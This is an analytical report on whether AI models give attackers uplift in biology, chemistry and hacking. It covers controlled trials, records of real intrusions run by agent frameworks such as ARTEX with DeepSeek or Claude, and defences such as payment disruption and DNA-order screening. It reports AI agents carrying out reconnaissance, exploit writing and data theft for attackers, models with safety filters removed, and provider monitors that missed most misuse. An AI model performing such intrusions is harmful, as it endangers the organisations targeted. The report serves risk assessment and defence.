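Amazon counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least a tenth of the rating scale. The improvement also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. The model may still have helped with biology, because a standard this strict can miss real but modest improvements.

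The trial also shows that the quality of a model's answers can be a poor guide to uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 69 percent of the chemical plans made with it, yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. People with a search engine may have found adequate information anyway, or instruction may not have helped with the difficult parts of the plan.

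After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. The model fell below the threshold in a repeat test. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Developers of open models cannot rely on such safeguards.

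### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far of whether models help people carry out experiments, not just plan them. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet.

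Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, that interval corresponds to a success rate with a model of between just under 2 percent and about 17 percent. The trial therefore does not establish whether the models hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

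The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress gives more information. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading of the trial is that models help modestly, though they may not help at all.

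A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees to make bacteria produce a particular protein. The paper reports that four of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded within two attempts, compared with three of the five using only the internet. However, its count of individual attempts implies that only two people in the internet-only group succeeded. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

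The UK's AISI has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. This is consistent with Scale AI's result, since writing a protocol is a written task. AISI also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That would conflict with Active Site's result only if people without AI did much worse, since five of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks using only the internet.

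### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill, not knowledge. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and struggle to put it into words. Active Site's trial partly supports this view. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that text describes poorly.

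But the tasks that people failed only partly fit the argument. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which required them to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials. The models often got both wrong. Some participants therefore failed because they lacked knowledge that better models could supply, so this trial does not show that a lack of practical skill will keep novices out.

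Automation could also make manual skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at laboratory automation tasks. A novice would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose operator could refuse the work.

The trial also did not measure how many attackers would fail to obtain a laboratory and materials, because Active Site provided both. Controls on suppliers, including screening of DNA orders, could therefore be valuable whether or not models make the laboratory work easier.

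### How one generation of models changed the result for hacking

Hacking requires no laboratory work, so an AI agent can potentially do all of it. But at first, a trial found little uplift here too. AISI commissioned RAND to run the trial between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested models including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three complete simulated attacks.

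Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for participants with technical experience, but the uplift estimates for completing an attack were generally not statistically significant. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI encountered them, and 40 percent of this group had to ask at least three more times. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would avoid this delay.

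RAND then gave the same challenges to newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a program got stuck.

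The follow-up is strong evidence that the trial's result no longer holds, even though it did not compare groups of people as an uplift trial would. A novice who can install the agent can now leave the hacking to it. The follow-up describes models that were publicly available as of April 2026. Open models should have reached that level by about November, based on AISI's estimate of how far they lag in hacking.

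The simulated systems had no active defenders, so the result is most relevant to neglected networks with known flaws. Owners of these networks can no longer put off repairs on the assumption that only experts could exploit the flaws.

### Why the results differ

In biology, the type of task best explains the conflicting results. Scale AI and Active Site both studied novices using models from around mid-2025, but Scale AI found a large effect on written problems, while Active Site found no clear effect on completing laboratory work. How each trial scored participants probably matters too. Scale AI marked answers to separate questions, whereas an attack plan or a laboratory project can fail because of a single bad step.

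In hacking, the challenges stayed the same, and the change came from newer models that solved them. The move from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that does the work probably contributed too, because it removed most of a novice's opportunities to make mistakes.

The evidence about which participants benefit most is weaker. RAND's hacking trial suggests that novices gain more than technical users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that in biology, people with some university training may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no significant difference by prior biology experience, but it examined this only for growing cells and recruited only people with little laboratory experience.

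### Six attributes of a threat actor

Most trials study novices, partly because they are easier to recruit than experts. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes that developers use six attributes to describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model. Five have five tiers, and the other, operational infrastructure, has four. The table's last column applies the taxonomy to Active Site's trial.

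| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Active Site's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Mostly lowest tier |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Mostly lowest two tiers |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people do everything | An institution of 100 or more people | Lowest tier; they worked alone |
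| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Second tier; they had access to a laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Unclear; the trial supplied materials |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Fourth tier; they had eight weeks |

A real novice with no help might know as little as the participants did but would probably have a much worse laboratory. A skilled group would differ from the participants in most rows of the table. Its members could recognise a model's mistakes, divide up the work and try again after a failure.

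A result for novices is therefore weak evidence about such a group. Experts may gain less from a model than novices do because they already know much of the information it provides, or they may gain more because they can use a good suggestion where a novice would fail at the next step.

Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 5 to 7 percent and experts' chance from 40 to 44 percent. The relative increase is larger for novices, at 40 percent compared with 10, but each expert's chance rises by twice as many percentage points. Whether the model enables more attacks by experts than by novices then depends on how many of each want to attack, which an uplift trial does not measure.

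Zhang's taxonomy comes from a master's project and takes its tiers mainly from earlier research on terrorism and cybersecurity. It describes kinds of attackers without estimating how likely or dangerous each one is. It is mainly useful for exposing developers' vague assumptions about attackers. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' safety frameworks and found that some used terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model because they had different attackers in mind. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly haven't published descriptions of the attackers they are concerned about.

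### Trials and the timing of open releases

Every model named in these trials is closed, and Amazon does not name the one it tested. Active Site's results are still relevant to open weights, because a closed model without its safety filters resembles an open model that someone has altered. The results are less relevant to current open models, which are more capable than the closed models of mid-2025.

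Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, reports these figures in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether faster tests are still reliable. This depends on the developer being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. Righetti acknowledges that this does not work for releases that cannot be reversed, so the developer of an open model would need the results before publishing the weights.

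Trials of closed models could give defenders early warning of what open models will soon offer, but only if researchers publish within about three months, which is how long open models now take to catch up. Active Site published its results six months after its trial ended, and RAND published its hacking study four months after its own trial ended.

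## Records of real attacks: which steps AI is used for

Records of real attacks show how criminals and spies use AI models, whereas uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with them under controlled conditions. The records are incomplete because investigators can't see what attackers manage to hide, but they can help defenders work out which steps attackers use AI for and which still take human effort. Nearly all the detailed records are about hacking.

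### Looking for the expensive stages

Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software can take an expert months, which has kept some attacks out of most criminals' reach. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the cost of such stages. They developed their framework at Google DeepMind to estimate how much a model lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, except that the basket contains types of attack.

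The framework has four steps:

1. **Choose the attacks.** Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These are phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a site with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and zero-day attacks (using a flaw that the software's maker does not know about).
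2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They split attacks into stages and look for the ones that cost the attacker most.
3. **Test the model on the bottlenecks.** The tests should measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.
4. **Calculate a cost score.** A high "cost differential score" warns defenders that a model could make attacks much cheaper. The results for each stage suggest which defences to strengthen first.

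The stages come from the Cyberattack Chain, a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin. To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues consulted the incident records of Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. The experts estimated the days of labour and direct expenses for each stage, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A second expert reviewed or independently estimated every case.

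Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Builds or adapts tools for the attack | 9 | 36% |
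| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run them | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |

The two preparatory stages account for more than half of the cost. A model that made weaponisation free would reduce the cost of these attacks by an average of 36 percent, while one that made installation free would reduce it by only 3 percent. The dollar figures are less reliable than the shares because a single case can distort them. Leaving out SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020, lowers the average cost of the last stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

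A stage can also take a Google specialist little effort and still stop most criminals, who may not know how to do it. All 13 attackers got into their targets, so the survey doesn't show where attacks usually fail. It is a reasonable guide to which parts of an elite attack take the most effort, but a defender who mostly faces ordinary criminals needs other evidence.

### Gemini's scores

Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The challenges were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

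Gemini solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), solving 40 percent of those challenges. It solved 30 percent of the challenges on developing malware, 11 percent of those on reconnaissance and about 6 percent of those on exploiting flaws. Many failures came from simple mistakes in commands, or from repeatedly trying small variations of a generic approach.

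Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That was a fair description of early 2025, but the scores are now out of date, because the Claude models in RAND's follow-up and the open-weight Kimi K3 have since completed whole simulated attacks. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

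### From solve rates to defenders' priorities

The method will stay useful longer than the scores, but the paper leaves out its last step. It contains solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential cost reductions, but no numerical cost score.

A solve rate cannot replace an estimate of how much time and money a model saves an attacker. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a set of challenges. If it has a 40 percent chance on each attempt at any challenge, five independent attempts will produce at least one success 92 percent of the time, and an attacker who can keep retrying has little need for an expert. If it always solves the same 40 percent, retrying doesn't help. The attacker also has to spend time checking the model's work. To estimate the savings, researchers would have to compare the time and money an attacker spends with and without the model, as the framework's third step recommends.

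The groups of challenges are also very small. Gemini solved 6 of 15 challenges in operational security, 3 of 10 in malware, 1 of 9 in reconnaissance and 1 of 16 in exploiting flaws. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 16 to 68 percent for operational security and from less than 1 to 48 percent for reconnaissance, so the test does not establish that Gemini was better at operational security than at reconnaissance. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it may have done well on operational security partly because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands.

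They still name reconnaissance, along with evasion and persistence, as an area where AI shows significant potential and researchers have paid too little attention. One success in nine attempts is weak support for that claim. The usage records are better evidence, because they show that attackers asked AI to research known software flaws and the systems and staff of the organisations they were targeting.

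But those records have their own bias, because the data on misuse came from Gemini, a closed service that Google monitors, and covered hacking groups that Google already knew about. Many entries show what an attacker asked but not whether the answer helped. If Gemini refused requests related to one stage of an attack, attackers may have stopped asking or gone elsewhere, which would make that stage look unimportant. Someone running an altered open-weight model might use AI for quite different stages.

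### What attackers did with closed models in 2026

Attackers were still getting unimpressive results from AI at the end of 2025. In November, the accountancy body ICAEW reported that Google had found existing AI attack tools were still being tested and were not very successful. Anthropic had also acknowledged that Claude made mistakes when an attacker used it, such as inventing usernames and passwords.

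The reports from 2026 describe more serious uses. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites three of these reports. In May, Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets with a zero-day exploit, and judged with high confidence that they had used AI to develop it. In June, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware, steal passwords and extract data. In July, OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

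Of these cases, Google's matters most for Rodriguez and colleagues' framework, because it concerns weaponisation, the stage their experts found most expensive, and suggests that AI has started to lower that cost. The size of the reduction is unclear from one case, since the criminals might have found the flaw without AI a few weeks later.

Another case shows how little an attacker may need to contribute. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude carried out most of the steps from reconnaissance to theft. It researched the companies' exposed systems, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

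Uren argues that the same hacker could now do this on his own computer with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, because ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. This is plausible given how well open models perform in tests, but it is a claim about what attackers could do. Evidence that they actually do it is more recent.

### ARTEX and DeepSeek

The best-documented use of an open-weight model in real attacks came in October 2026 and involved ARTEX, a free program that runs a language model as a team of hacking agents. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own, but the operator can connect it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or many other providers, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. One agent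 plans the intrusion and assigns tasks, and the others carry them out and record what they learn.

Attackers adopted ARTEX almost immediately. Hale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, reports an FBI warning that they had been using it since at least August to automate intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. Autumn-27 withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating, and published attack software, like published model weights, is practically impossible to recall.

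The security company CrowdStrike then found Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, using ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on several high-value targets. One ARTEX server targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The attackers used DeepSeek for most of the work. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points, while the agents selected the commands and switched to another route when one failed.

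It is less clear how often the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told reporters that the group had compromised about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from less than 5 percent to about 70 percent.

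The use of DeepSeek also doesn't prove that the group ran downloaded weights, because DeepSeek sells access to its models through its own service. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *금융권 해킹 '아르텍스' 뜯어보니…딥시크 연동 확인*, reports that an ARTEX update added a search function that calls this service. If Vapor Panda was a customer, DeepSeek could have seen its requests and closed its account, so the attack would not show what happens when a developer loses control of its weights.

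Help Net Security also describes an attack that divided the work differently, with the attackers doing the earliest stages themselves and using AI for the later ones. The security company Kaspersky investigated the attack, which targeted schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and explored for about a day, then went quiet for two weeks before installing an agent from another free program, CyberStrikeAI. The agent secured their access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

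For some of the most prominent attacks, nobody outside the investigation knows which model the attackers used. In October, an attack forced the European Commission to take several applications offline. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but did not name it, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX, but even if it was, the underlying model could have been open or closed.

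### More attacks of a familiar kind

The NCSC made the broadest official statement on 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using programs such as ARTEX. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to models that companies host.

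The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. They included default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

Building special tools was the largest expense in the 13 historical attacks that Google's experts priced, but ARTEX users mostly skip that step by using existing tools against known weaknesses. The scarce resource for this kind of attack is the operator's time. According to The Vanguard USA, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. In the formula for expected harm, the main effect so far is on the number of attempts.

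The number of attempts has risen far less than the number of commands, because the agents waste many commands on trial and error. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October up to the time of its report. Some of that increase may have come from investigators learning what to look for, since ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts.

The seven types of attack in Google DeepMind's basket also fit current attacks imperfectly. According to the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026, as summarised in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, a flaw in a public-facing application, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote service. Misuse of valid accounts has no category of its own in the basket, although the challenges cover it as a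 technique. Rodriguez and colleagues intended to keep updating the basket, and these figures support doing so, because a fixed list of attacks becomes less representative as attackers move to whatever AI has made easiest.

The speed of an attack affects which defences are useful. A Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a cloud service in five minutes. A company that relies on staff reading alerts the next morning will be too late. Measures that keep intruders out, or automatically limit what a stolen account can do, don't depend on anyone reacting in time.

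The attackers' haste also helps defenders, because ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious activity and by default does not hide it. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to help attackers avoid detection, but so far most users of these programs seem to have chosen speed over stealth. The NCSC warns that future programs may be harder to detect, so defenders should be cautious about treating detection as a permanent solution.

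People are still directing the attacks. Rohit Nambiar, one of Google's threat analysts, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of attacks without a human in the loop. He described the activity in Google's report as a warning shot by unskilled attackers. But Microsoft's list of ARTEX users includes Salt Typhoon, a group that has broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. Experienced groups may get more out of the same software because they know better which targets to choose and what to do when an agent gets stuck.

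### Why terrorists may not follow

Terrorists have adopted AI much more slowly than hackers have. They have used it mainly for propaganda and translation, with little visible effect. Some terrorism researchers think this will continue, because terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA adapted a pocket parking timer sold to motorists. On this view, a group that can already use guns and simple bombs has little reason to attempt a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Governments that focus on such attacks also have less money and attention for the hostile states and criminals who already use AI.

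This is a good argument about what most terrorists are likely to do. Whether it also applies to biological weapons depends on why terrorists have avoided them. If simpler weapons meet their needs, better models will make little difference. If they have held back because biological weapons are too hard to make, a model that removed some of the difficulty could lead them to try.

Al-Qaeda's history suggests that difficulty was at least part of the reason for the lack of past attacks. The group was interested enough in chemical, biological and radiological weapons to invest significantly in them in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. The trials with novices are therefore more relevant to this threat than the lack of past attacks, and so far they have found that models help modestly, if at all, with the laboratory work.

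Attackers who prefer cheap and familiar tools may still use AI, which is becoming cheaper and more familiar. Open-weight models cost nothing to download, and hackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release. This preference makes AI-written phishing or an automated attack on a hospital's network more likely, although it makes an AI-designed pathogen unlikely.

### What investigators cannot see

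RUSI reported in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. Whether misuse is documented depends on how the attacker runs the model, and the companies that run closed models are much better placed to document it. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that criminals prefer closed models.

| How the attacker runs the model | Who else could see the requests |
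|---|---|
| Closed model through the attacker's own account | The developer |
| Closed model through an illegal reseller | The developer, under someone else's account, and perhaps the reseller |
| Open model on a hosting company's service | The hosting company |
| Open model on rented computers | Usually nobody, though the cloud provider knows who is renting |
| Open model on the attacker's own computers | Nobody |

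Suppose attackers use closed models in 300 attacks and private copies of open models in 700. Developers detect and publish 40 percent of the closed-model attacks (120 cases), but investigators identify the model in only 5 percent of the open-model attacks (35 cases). More than three-quarters of the published cases then involve closed models, even though attackers used open ones more than twice as often. The published cases would look the same if attackers preferred closed models and investigators found both kinds equally often.

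Even developers of closed models miss a lot of misuse. In more than 1,000 sessions with the lone hacker whom Uren describes, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. But a developer that keeps its logs can search them again after learning about an attack. If the attacker runs a private copy of an open model, only the attacker would have any logs.

Investigators sometimes find evidence of how attackers used AI. CrowdStrike recovered the transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents because the group's server was intermittently exposed to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The lone hacker revealed his name and home city by editing his CV on the compromised server he used to launch attacks. Discoveries like these depend on attackers being careless, so the published cases probably make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

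Internet scans can find programs like ARTEX, but they don't show which model a program is using, and many of the machines may belong to legitimate testers. The security firm Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Another firm, Censys, found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX itself, as TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports. Only about 10 percent of those copies were on machines that also ran a tool commonly used in attacks.

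The NCSC's statement is some evidence that open models now matter in practice, but the agency did not estimate how many attackers used them or went through resellers. The resellers' business suggests that some attackers still value hosted models enough to obtain access illegally. These attackers may want better performance or lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

Uncertainty about which models attackers use especially affects account bans and monitoring, because their value depends heavily on how many attackers use closed models. An intruder's actions leave the same traces in a victim's logs whichever model the intruder used, so the evidence that attackers rely on leaked passwords and exposed systems is much stronger than any estimate of which models they prefer.

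Better records would help governments decide how much to rely on controls over models. Investigators could routinely report which model an attacker used and whether it ran on a hosted service. Hosting companies could publish counts of the misuse they detect, as some developers of closed models do. RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use becomes routine. Clearer powers might help the police obtain records from hosting companies, but they would usually still need the attacker's computer to learn about private use.

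## Tests and case studies of defences outside the model

Most attackers with a private copy of an open-weight model still need something from other people, such as a bank account, a piece of DNA, an unpatched computer, or a website that hosts a modified image generator. The frameworks assume that defenders can still act at these later points after the weights are public. The most thorough test of that assumption comes from the spam trade of 2010, well before criminals had useful language models.

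### Following spam to the bank

Most anti-spam work in 2010 filtered messages or blocked their senders. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs after someone clicks. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and visited the sites, which sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks took the money and who shipped the goods.

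Spammers usually advertised these shops for "affiliate programmes", businesses that supplied the website, handled payment and delivery, and paid the spammer a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. Each programme also needed a domain name, servers and a bank willing to accept card payments.

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the step where spammers had the fewest alternatives and switching would cost the most. Domain names were easy to replace, even though a single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the domains. A name could cost less than a dollar in bulk, and spammers moved easily between registrars. Servers were just as easy to replace because spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies.

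The 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods that the spam advertised. Banks were hard to replace because few knowingly accept such risky customers and opening a new account took days or weeks. The 95 percent figure weights each site by the amount of spam advertising it, not by its sales. It also relies on the assumption that every site in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

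### What happened when card networks acted

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and around the same time owners of counterfeited brands began sending card networks evidence from undercover purchases. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years to find out whether these measures worked.

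An account named in a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table shows the result of the researchers' next attempt to buy from a programme after it stopped using an account, split by whether there had been a complaint about that account.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
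|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, but most found another. Pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but with only 16 accounts, that difference could be due to chance.

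The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign succeeded. Programmes told their advertisers to stop sending customers because banks had cut the programmes off, and a participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. About 90 percent of them closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because it covered every known programme and targeted each replacement account. The complaints against pharmacies were less complete, and the pharmacies had a larger and more profitable business to protect.

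Banks that took risky customers commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months in case buyers demanded refunds. A seller who lost an account could also lose this money, often more than $1 million, even after finding a new bank. The purchase that led to the complaint cost a few tens of dollars. This figure excludes the cost of the staff who investigated the sites and handled the complaints, but brand owners had a commercial reason to pay them.

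The sellers adapted. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to exclude undercover buyers. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales with false category codes. Close to 90 percent of pharmacy transactions were coded correctly in 2010, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent were coded falsely. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while still selling those of other companies.

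Some programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, without success. A seller can change payment methods only if its customers will use the new one. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found the same problem at vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers. Researchers and police had disrupted its access to PayPal, so it turned to Bitcoin. Its leaked database shows that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Bitcoin has become easier to use since then, so the effect might be smaller today.

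Payment firms can therefore do a lot against misuse that is sold as a product to the public, such as an app that makes fake nude images, but much less against spies or terrorists, who have no customers.

### How gene synthesis screening works

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the gene's sequence to a company that makes DNA to order. Nearly all orders are for medicine, research or industry. But someone could use the same service to make a pathogen without obtaining a live sample, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) explains.

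Suppliers can make two checks. In sequence screening, they compare an order with databases of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. In legitimacy screening, they check whether the customer has a good reason to want a sequence that the software has flagged. Both checks are necessary because vaccine researchers often need parts of dangerous pathogens.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in biology, because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on it. Like other adaptations, a supplier's check works no matter which AI model the customer used.

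### What the software detects

Screening software does well on known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 percent of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

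AI has made nucleic acid screening harder, because protein design programs can propose new versions of a known protein that may work in the same way. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) found that screening tools did not reliably detect these redesigned sequences. The design programs were open source, so nobody could withdraw them. The researchers worked with the makers of four screening tools to correct the weakness before publishing. After the update, the tools detected on average about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their harmful function.

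In July 2026, the same group published a harder test, using shorter pieces of 5,505 potentially dangerous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the four corrected tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Upgraded versions of both did better.

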